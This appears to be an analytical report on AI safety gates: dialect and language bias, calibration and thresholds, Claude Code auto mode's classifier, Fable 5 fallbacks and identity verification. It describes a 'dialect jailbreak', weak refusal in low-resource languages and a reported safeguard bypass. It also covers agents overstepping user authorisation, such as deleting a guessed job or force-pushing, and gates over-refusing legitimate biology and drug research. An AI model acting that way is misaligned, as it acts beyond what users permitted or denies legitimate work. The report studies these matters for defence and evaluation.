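Research on dialect began with classifiers for offensive posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which such classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect, so part of the error was in the labels.

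Newer tools have similar problems. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the false positive rate of one emotion classifier was 25% on texts with few features of African American English and 60% on texts with many.

The evidence on dialect is weaker for assistants. Haq and Saldías report that instructions in African American English or Singlish nearly eliminated refusals, which they call a "dialect jailbreak", but those prompts also left out the sentence describing the user. Without that sentence, Gemma 3 gave 95 evasive replies to standard English, 116 to African American English and 16 to Singlish. Leaving out the description therefore seems to explain the drop for African American English, while Singlish may have had its own effect.

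Differences between languages can be much larger. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 harmful prompts in English but only 7 in Somali. Gemma 2 9B, which refused the most Somali prompts of the four older open models, refused all 100 in English and 60 in Somali. Guard models vary too. These F1 scores for judging replies come from *OpenGuardrails* (2025), whose authors build their own guardrail platform.

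| Guard model | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | 78.4% | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| WildGuard | 74.5% | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4% | 55.3% | 46.8% |

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards detect a harmful purpose in ten African languages, with about 1,000 prompts in each. Every scenario had two safe and two unsafe prompts, so a guard could not succeed by recognising the topic. Nearly half of the guards had F1 scores of 53.1% or lower, while random guessing would score about 50%. Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with unsafe prompts only because they wrote poorly in that language. Counting those replies as refusals would make a model look safer than it is, and this protection could disappear as the model got better at the language.

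Refusal rates differ less between languages when the requests are harmless. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages and collected 3,600 answers from each model. GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. Across all nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Whether a request counts as harmful can also depend on where the user lives. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions of unsafe requests from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions instead of translating one list. A threshold tuned to one jurisdiction's labels may enforce the wrong rule in another, even if the guard understands the language well.

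### Calibration within groups

*Multicalibration* requires scores to be calibrated within each group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Let $Y$ be 1 if the user has the intent and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be the score. For every group $G$ on the list and every score $v$, the average error must be at most a small tolerance $\alpha$:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y-s\mid s=v,\;x\in G\,]\,\bigr|\le\alpha$$

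A simple procedure looks for a group and score where the error is too large, adjusts those scores, and repeats until it finds none. Suppose the assistant picks the right meeting for 95% of English requests scored 0.9 but only 70% of Swahili ones. The procedure would change the English scores to 0.95 and the Swahili scores to 0.70. With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant would then act on the English requests and ask about the Swahili ones.

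*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies multicalibration to language models' confidence scores. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a version that runs in a large commercial system, but says industry has made little use of multicalibration, partly because existing methods can overfit and make a model worse. Overfitting is more likely when groups are small. By the earlier rule, supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error, so testing 50 groups separately takes about 15,000.

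Multicalibration also reproduces any bias in the labels. If annotators misread a dialect as threatening, the procedure will raise the scores of harmless messages in that dialect to match the mistaken labels. And it does nothing for groups the developer left off the list.

### Separate thresholds and monitoring

Giving each group its own threshold needs less data than recalibrating every score, because the developer only has to find where the right decision changes. *How AI Fails* (2025) shows that adjusting a single shared threshold does not remove the disparity between groups. At every setting of its sensitivity slider, a toxicity model flagged the same content more often in one dialect than in another.

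The evidence conflicts on whether setting a separate threshold for each language would work. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models' internal activity in 23 languages. In most of these languages, a harmfulness score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85, even when the models seldom refused. Scores were lower in languages with little training data, so a lower threshold there might catch many of the harmful prompts that the models missed. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that language alone hardly predicted when closed models failed, with an AUROC of 0.53. The combination of prompt and language reached 0.90. A threshold for each language would do little to prevent failures that depend on particular phrases.

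Calibration may also need a different signal in each language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) suggests that training mostly on English makes a model's final layer a poor source of confidence estimates in other languages, and uses earlier layers instead.

Users can exploit separate thresholds. If the gate is more lenient in one language, or towards people who say they are security professionals, a malicious user can translate the request or make the claim. The base rate of harmful requests in the lenient group then rises, so its threshold is no longer right.

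Developers therefore need to monitor a gate after release. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes AI Watchman, a 2025 system that tracks refusals across model families and detects unannounced policy changes. Refusal rates can show that the gate has changed, but they are a poor guide to changes among its users. In the security example, a tenfold fall in the base rate lowers the share of flagged requests only from 5.8% to 5.1%, and a small change in the mix of requests could have the same effect. If users start to mean something different by the same words, the share may not change at all, and developers could detect the shift only with fresh labels.

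### One threshold or equal error rates

Even perfect calibration within every group leaves a conflict. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a request is harmful are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier the message is from a malicious user than from an honest one. If $\pi$ is a group's base rate and $t$ is the threshold on calibrated scores, the gate holds a request back when

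$$\text{strength of evidence}>\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

In the security example, the gate holds back a request only if the evidence of harmful intent has a likelihood ratio above 5 for the public or above 50 for professionals. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 16, since the classifier flags 80% of harmful requests and 5% of honest ones. The gate therefore holds back flagged requests from the public and lets every request from professionals through. Its false positive rate is 5% for the public and zero for professionals, and its false negative rate is 20% for the public and 100% for professionals.

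To equalise both error rates, the gate would also have to hold back flagged professionals, only 1.6% of whom mean harm. The loss for the professionals would then rise from 200 units to 540. A single threshold can give equal error rates if the base rates are equal or the classifier never errs. It could also do so if the groups' messages happened to differ in just the right way, but a developer cannot count on that. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2017.

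The case for a single threshold is that it treats two people with the same estimated risk alike and gives the lowest total loss. Equalising error rates here means refusing 500 honest professionals to stop 8 malicious ones, even though everyone involved has agreed on how bad each mistake is.

Supporters of equal error rates object that a single threshold treats honest users differently depending on their group. An honest member of the public has a 5% chance of a refusal and an honest professional has none, only because other members of the public are more often malicious. The objection is more serious when the groups are ethnic or linguistic, since people don't choose who else belongs to such a group. The base rates may also be wrong. If they come from annotators who misread a dialect, a gate that looks calibrated will refuse the dialect's speakers too often, and the developer's own data will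 seem to justify the refusals.

When a user's goal is unclear, a single threshold on scores calibrated within each group is the better choice, because users can confirm what they meant, which gives the developer reliable labels, and because a needless question and a wrong action both affect the same user. When the question is whether a user has a harmful purpose, developers can rarely verify base rates or calibration, but they can measure how often the gate refuses requests they know to be honest, as Campbell and colleagues did with the competition. Comparing that rate across groups doesn't require an estimate of how many people in each group are malicious, so it is a useful check even for developers who prefer a single threshold.

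## Records from deployed assistants

Companies that run assistants can count how often their gates block an action, but they only sometimes learn whether a block was right. They learn this most often with gates that check authorisation, because a user who sees an agent overstep can object. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves the agent's actions in place of the user, shows how an authorisation gate performs.

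### How auto mode reads permission

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The agent may always read files and search code, since neither changes anything. It may also edit files inside the user's project, where version control lets the user review each change. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In Horvitz's terms, the first two tiers need no estimate of whether the user permits an action, because an unwanted action there does very little harm.

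For the remaining actions, the classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. In a case based on Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode blocks this because the job might have been someone else's. The user had not agreed to a deletion based on a guess, even if the agent guessed the goal correctly.

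The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that also received this material was worse at judging oversteps. One that received only the tool calls missed the fewest oversteps, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Without the tools' results, if the user never named a job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in the system or made it up.

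Information about what the user permitted can also get lost when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's messages would normally appear, so every task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions when the work is delegated, while it can still compare them with what the user said. It checks again when the second agent reports back.

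### Why auto mode has two stages

A quick check first answers yes or no, without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the classifier looks at the same material again, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one seldom runs. These are Anthropic's error rates:

| Classifier | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real calls) | Real oversteps missed (52 cases) | Simulated data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
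|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning can only clear actions that the quick check has flagged, so it lowers false positives and raises misses. Over 50 independent calls, the quick check alone has a 99% chance of wrongly blocking at least one, and adding reasoning lowers that chance to 18%. Most sessions with a wrong block continue, because the agent usually just has to find another route.

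Real calls are not independent, because a session tends to repeat the same kinds of action. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, correct or not. If every session there had 50 independent calls and the same error rate, 18% of them would include a wrong block. The reported figure may be lower because Gusto's sessions are shorter, or because its wrong blocks are rarer or cluster in a few sessions.

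The case for accepting the extra misses depends on the base rate of oversteps. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions go beyond what the user authorised. The quick check would stop 93 of them and block about 8,500 legitimate actions. The full system would stop 83 and block about 400 legitimate actions. Adding the reasoning stage therefore lets through 10 more oversteps and avoids about 8,100 wrong blocks, which is worthwhile unless an overstep is more than about 800 times as bad as a wrong block. An overstep may well be that bad if the agent could delete a production database. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on critical infrastructure.

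The miss rate is also uncertain. A rate of 17% means about 9 of the 52 oversteps were missed, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The two stages differ by five or six actions. Since 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number, the figures are probably averages over repeated runs.

### Consent that covers something else

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly recognised the action as dangerous and found a real sign of consent in the conversation, but the consent did not cover that action. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one.

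The classifier in effect estimates the probability that the user agreed to something like the action, when it should estimate the probability that the user agreed to its consequences. The first can be 0.95 while the second is 0.5, and a stricter threshold on the first would mostly block actions that users had approved. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version that gained more than it lost. The conversation may not contain the answer in some of these cases, since a user who says "clean up" may never have thought about the history. Settling them would require asking the user, and auto mode is meant to reduce such questions.

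By August 2026, according to Anthropic, the classifier had been changed to check whether an upload's destination was public or private, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes, so checking the destination helps the classifier distinguish cases it would otherwise judge the same way. Anthropic also stopped some decisions from depending on the estimate of consent. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks, so a user who wants this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. *Proactive Service Agents* proposes fixed limits of this kind, although this one holds even when the user's permission is clear.

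Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with simulated attacks inserted into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The 7% does not replace the earlier 17%, because Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, while the 52 oversteps came from agents that were trying to help.

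In addition to a controlled comparison with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions for review, and a language model graded the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose the mode themselves, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were three times as likely to be flagged as manually approved ones, serious harm would be slightly more common per session under auto mode.

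### A suggestion worth showing at 25%

Cursor, a code editor, accepts a much higher error rate for a much less serious mistake. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can build a threshold into such a model. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

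$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only when $p$ is above 25%. Horvitz's formula gives the same threshold for a loss of 0.25 and a gain of 0.75. The reward in the product also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones elsewhere in the code, so 25% illustrates the method and may not be the exact threshold in use.

Jackson and colleagues considered training a separate model to predict whether users would accept a suggestion, then hiding suggestions with low scores. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, apparently worked this way in 2022, with a cut-off of 15%. Jackson and colleagues instead trained the suggestion model itself, which doesn't have to output a probability. It only has to make a suggestion when a case falls above the threshold and abstain when it falls below, much like the classifiers that Charoenphakdee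 and colleagues trained for a fixed abstention penalty.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the model had learned to leave out mostly suggestions they would have rejected. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, 100 suggestions with 75 rejections became 79 suggestions with 54 rejections.

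Cursor could do this because its users constantly supply labels. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company can release a new version and collect the resulting data within two hours. Acceptance is an imperfect label, since a programmer may accept a suggestion and then rewrite it. But acceptances are far more plentiful than Anthropic's 52 recorded oversteps, and no comparable source of labels exists for a user's purpose.

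### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was much better for the user than a refusal.

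Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that it expected to be harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. The margin was much larger than for any earlier Claude model. Anthropic lowered the probability of harm at which the classifiers block a request, though it did not publish the threshold. The margin also allows for scoring errors, because the classifiers may still block a harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is.

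For the most sensitive requests, the gate makes little attempt to work out who means harm. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment by Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by attacking them | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
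| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic accepts that high-risk dual use is everyday work for security professionals. Its legitimacy depends on who does it and whether the target's owner has agreed, and the text of a request seldom proves either. Fable 5 therefore blocks the whole category until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows are trustworthy. The same problem arises when a phone's owner and a thief send identical messages about it, but here Anthropic chose to block legitimate and malicious users alike because it judged the possible harm to be much greater.

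According to Anthropic, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. That figure includes correct fallbacks as well as errors, but most of the affected users were probably honest. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers divert it to the weaker model. At a fallback rate of 5%, they also divert 499 harmless sessions. If each honest user loses 1 unit by getting the weaker model's answer, the classifiers are worthwhile when diverting the malicious session prevents more than 499 units of harm. That is easy to believe for help with a biological weapon, but much less clear for help with a minor software flaw.

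An average over all sessions also hides which users the fallbacks affect. If 3% of sessions involve biology or security work and all of them fall back, while 1% of the other sessions do, the overall rate is about 4%. A biologist would find the model unusable for work, though most other users would hardly notice the gate.

### Moving the boundary

Anthropic first made the cybersecurity gate stricter. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The controls ended on 30 June.

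Anthropic's tests had found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that the reported technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The new classifier therefore probably prevented little harm directly. Weighing only the harm from answering against the benefit to honest users might not have justified it. But a developer also has to consider whether a regulator will allow the model to stay available, and losing access altogether would have been worse for those users than extra false positives.

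Anthropic later made the biology gate less strict. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because developing a precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Beneficial and harmful work can look alike in this field. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also expects capable attackers to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

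In August 2026, the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

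A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement as 85% fewer triggers on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two measures can differ. For example, if 900 of 1,000 fallbacks came from elementary questions and 100 from research, cutting only the first group by 85% would reduce the total by 76.5%. Neither figure shows whether misses increased. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use requests, but did not give a miss rate with the announcement.

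The September release also changed the cybersecurity gate. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session than with the previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let users ask Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. A fall in interventions can therefore mean that a classifier has become more accurate or that the developer has decided to allow more. In the model's system card, a report on its safety tests, Anthropic says that the margin remained wide because Fable 5.1 was more capable. It also says that the safeguards trigger less often on harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than Opus 5's.

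### The same gate in different products

The handling of a flagged request depends on how the user reaches the model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Anthropic's apps automatically send most flagged requests to an Opus model, which stays selected for the rest of the conversation. If users turn this off, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who use Fable through the API have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. The same false positive can therefore lead to a slightly weaker answer in one product and no answer in another.

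The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. This broad check helps catch dangerous material in attachments, but it makes a flag weaker evidence of the user's purpose. For example, someone who asks for a summary of a folder may not know what is in it.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears. It does so to make repeated attacks more expensive, and only in the categories where it says false positives are rarest, including biology. As of September 2026, honest users whose biology requests were wrongly flagged could therefore pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer. The charge deters attackers who have to try repeatedly much more than it deters a user who is flagged once, but it adds to the loss from each false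 positive, and a consistent threshold should account for that.

### Measurements from outside

Independent testers triggered the gate when they tried to measure Fable's abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from the launch in June. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. The organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes a high refusal rate on biology and cybersecurity questions, which The Batch puts at nearly 100%.

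In September, testers repeated the exercise with Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports how many tasks required the fallback models. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran 10,552 attempts at biology tasks and counted the refusals.

| Model and test | Tester | Tasks refused or passed to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, general index | Artificial Analysis | about 8% |
| Fable 5, Agents' Last Exam | Its organisers | about 35% |
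| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Vals AI | 9% (23 of 267) |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | Vals AI | 74% (195 of 262) |
| Fable 5.1, SpatialBench-Verified, run in Claude Code | LatchBio | 16.8% |
| Fable 5.1, SpatialBench-Verified, run in the Pi software | LatchBio | 49.3% |

These rates are consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because the tests contain far more science and technical work than ordinary use does. The fallbacks are spread unevenly across tasks. Counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered its overall score at Vals AI only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%.

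LatchBio's results, which came after the August revision, still include refusals of every long task and nearly every task on drug development. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered 7 of 100 questions. It almost always refused questions about how viruses evade immunity, but it also refused to interpret how human gene variants affect the response to a drug. It never refused questions about zebrafish, mice and other laboratory organisms.

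Whether these refusals count as false positives depends on the definition. Anthropic uses the term for flagged requests that are outside the topics the classifier should flag. Professional drug design falls within those topics, so refusing such a request is correct by the company's definition, even if the person asking is developing a medicine. If a false positive is any legitimate request that was refused, nearly all of the refusals in these tests qualify, because the people sending the requests were measuring the model's abilities. Researchers may therefore notice no change when the company announces a fall in false positives.

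The difference between the last two rows of the table is harder to defend under either definition. Claude Code and Pi are both harnesses, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The biology tasks were the same in both, so neither the danger nor the user's purpose can explain why refusals nearly tripled. With Opus 5, the pattern reversed on all of LatchBio's tests except those about biosecurity. A classifier that reads the whole conversation evidently reacts to the harness's wording, so a threshold tuned in one product may be too strict or too loose in another.

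On tasks unrelated to biosecurity, most of these blocks came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands. In 40% of these late blocks, the model had opened a file of biological data. LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model so that users don't lose the work already done. The gate has more information about what the user is doing when it blocks late, but an honest user loses more than from a block at the start.

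### Checking who is asking

OpenAI also uses fallback, but it has relied more on verifying users' identities. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. From February 2026, OpenAI let people verify their identity if they wanted to do potentially risky security work.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how classifiers looked for signs of suspicious activity among users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, who had not joined the verification programme. OpenAI could reroute these users' requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and they could regain the stronger model by joining the programme. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small share of traffic and acknowledged that it could catch legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

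These checks initially applied to accounts, and OpenAI planned to move mostly to checks on individual requests. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is malicious and, as in the earlier security example, each flag multiplies the odds of malice by 16. If flags are independent, one raises the probability to 0.16%, two to 2.5% and three to 29%. Account checks can therefore combine weak evidence that checks on individual requests would miss. But an honest security researcher's flags are not independent, because the same job triggers them every day. The tenth flag adds almost no evidence beyond the first, so a gate that keeps multiplying the odds will soon put the probability that the researcher is an attacker close to 100%.

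OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the November 2026 rules for developers who use its specialised cyber models. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may suspend access while it reviews the case. If a company gives each customer a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend access only for the customer concerned. Otherwise the whole company may lose access, so one user's false positive can affect everyone who shares the connection. Developers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends.

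The verification programme has since become a set of tiers called Daybreak. OpenAI describes a Blue tier, in which its general models refuse less often when verified users do defensive work, such as analysing malware, but the standard safeguards on the Astra models stay in place. A Red tier relaxes those safeguards too and adds specialised models for authorised attacks on a client's systems. It requires stronger checks, so the checks are stricter where a wrongly approved user could do more harm.

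Verification replaces part of the guess about purpose with facts that a company can check. Like the proof of purchase in the phone example, it is easier for honest users to pass. It also gives users a reason to avoid misuse, since OpenAI knows whom to hold responsible. But verifying identity doesn't establish purpose, because a verified employee can turn malicious and a thief can take over a verified account. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, and adds monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations to the identity check. Approval also covers only a particular user, project and model.

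Anthropic has similar programmes for security work and the life sciences. As of September 2026, it offered Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, only to a set of US organisations. Honest users outside such programmes still face the ordinary safeguards. An independent researcher without an employer to vouch for them may find it as hard to prove their purpose as an attacker does, so verification shifts some false positives from the classifier to the application process.

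Under OpenAI's public rule for age prediction in ChatGPT, the system applies the under-18 experience when it is unsure whether a user is an adult. Age is not intent, but the rule is based on the same reasoning about unequal losses. The number of adults who get the restricted version also depends on how well the system can tell ages apart.

### What the companies tell their models to assume

The companies' written policies seem to call for more trust in users than these gates allow. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the best reply for the whole group. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to assume good intent. Neither seems to support refusing a drug researcher's question.

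Part of the difference comes from the size of the possible harm. The constitution itself makes an exception for tasks where one malicious sender could do enough damage, and Fable's classifiers apply that exception to whole topics. They judge less finely than the constitution's approach because a developer sets a topic's boundary in advance, while a model can consider the particular message. The developer gains consistency, but users asking about those topics lose the chance that context would count in their favour.

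Assuming good intent can mean starting with a low probability of harm, which evidence may then raise, or setting a high threshold that ordinary suspicion should not reach. OpenAI's cybersecurity rules fit the first meaning better. New users start with access to the general models and may lose some of it after enough suspicious activity. For the riskiest work, users have no access until they show who they are.

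The defaults also differ between kinds of intent. For most requests, a Claude model starts from a charitable view of the user's purpose. Auto mode starts from a strict view of authorisation, under which silence doesn't count as permission. This difference makes sense because a user can easily grant a missing permission but can't easily prove a harmless purpose. If the default for purpose were also strict, many honest users would be unable to satisfy it.

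### Misses that nobody records

Blocked requests leave a record, and users complain about the ones they consider mistaken, but a harmful request that gets through looks like any other successful request. In the example of 10,000 sessions with one malicious user, the gate diverts 500 sessions (5.00%) if it catches that user and 499 (4.99%) if it does not. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about misses from the fallback rates that companies publish.

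Attack tests provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic reports that outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat Fable 5's classifiers before its release and found no method that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks. This is evidence that such methods are hard to find, but it doesn't measure the share of malicious requests that get an answer in ordinary use, which also depends on how many attackers there are and how they word their requests.

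Privacy rules limit what a company can examine afterwards. Anthropic initially kept all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. By September, it let eligible business customers use the model without this storage and was preparing a system in which customers hold the data and, by default, do any human review themselves. These changes give customers control of their information but leave Anthropic with fewer examples from which to estimate its error rates, unless customers report what they find.

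Even the records on authorisation cover only mistakes that someone noticed. Anthropic's 52 oversteps came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes any overstep that neither the employee nor a reviewer recognised. If the classifier is also more likely to miss those oversteps, its true miss rate is above 17%.

A developer could estimate how many oversteps go unnoticed by comparing user objections with a separate review of the same sessions. Suppose users object to 30 oversteps in a month, reviewers find 30, and 10 appear on both lists. The reviewers found a third of the oversteps that users objected to. If they also found a third of all oversteps, the total is 90, and 40 of them are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if the oversteps that users overlook are also harder for reviewers to spot. A developer can't use this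 method to estimate how often the assistant misses harmful purposes, because users who mean harm don't report that the assistant helped them.

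## Studies of how people respond to questions, refusals and approval prompts

To set thresholds for acting, asking and waiting, a developer needs to know how much a question bothers the user and how often the answer is right. The earlier worked examples used assumed values. Researchers have measured some of the real ones, mostly with paid participants who had no reason to mislead the system.

### Questions about what the user wants

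Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, measured both in a simulated online shop. Participants read a product's description, which then disappeared, and answered questions about the product with "yes", "no" or "not sure" until the system found it or they gave up. The system silently corrected one group's wrong answers and used the other group's answers as given.

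| | Wrong answers corrected (53 people) | Answers used as given (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Average time per answer | 7.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they were tired of questions | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

In the second group, wrong answers led the system to ask worse questions, so people had to answer more of them. The participants were paid workers looking for an assigned product, and someone who wants a meeting cancelled would probably put up with far fewer than 11 questions. The error rate stayed about the same from the first question to the last. A few questions drew most of the wrong answers, so a developer could improve accuracy by dropping or rewording those. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*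 (2024) reports that specific questions work better than generic ones, and that short, ambiguous searches gain the most from them.

A question can also make users less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. This group was more satisfied, but reviewed the recommendations for 55 seconds on average, compared with 81 in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the sound ones, 76% compared with 61%, so some of the extra trust was deserved.

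The effect was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault on those topics and 43% of recommendations with a fault elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wants to install the lock personally, then recommend a suitable lock that arrives after the user's deadline. Users seem to check related points less once they have settled one. A developer who measures only the time users spend answering will therefore underestimate the downside of asking a question.

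### Approval prompts

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it tested how well people catch dangerous actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of a routine one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

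The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. Having the same testers check everything the classifier allowed would therefore have caught only about one in twenty of its misses. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

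Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in 1,000 were dangerous. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. They may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the rejection rate does not measure how well they spot danger, but it suggests that people engage when they can compare a proposal with what they asked for.

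The testers were not working on their own code and risked nothing, so developers protecting their own database might catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, though it had acknowledged earlier that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Low stakes explain the decline within sessions less well, since the stakes were just as low at the start. However, testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start, in which case fatigue caused only part of the decline.

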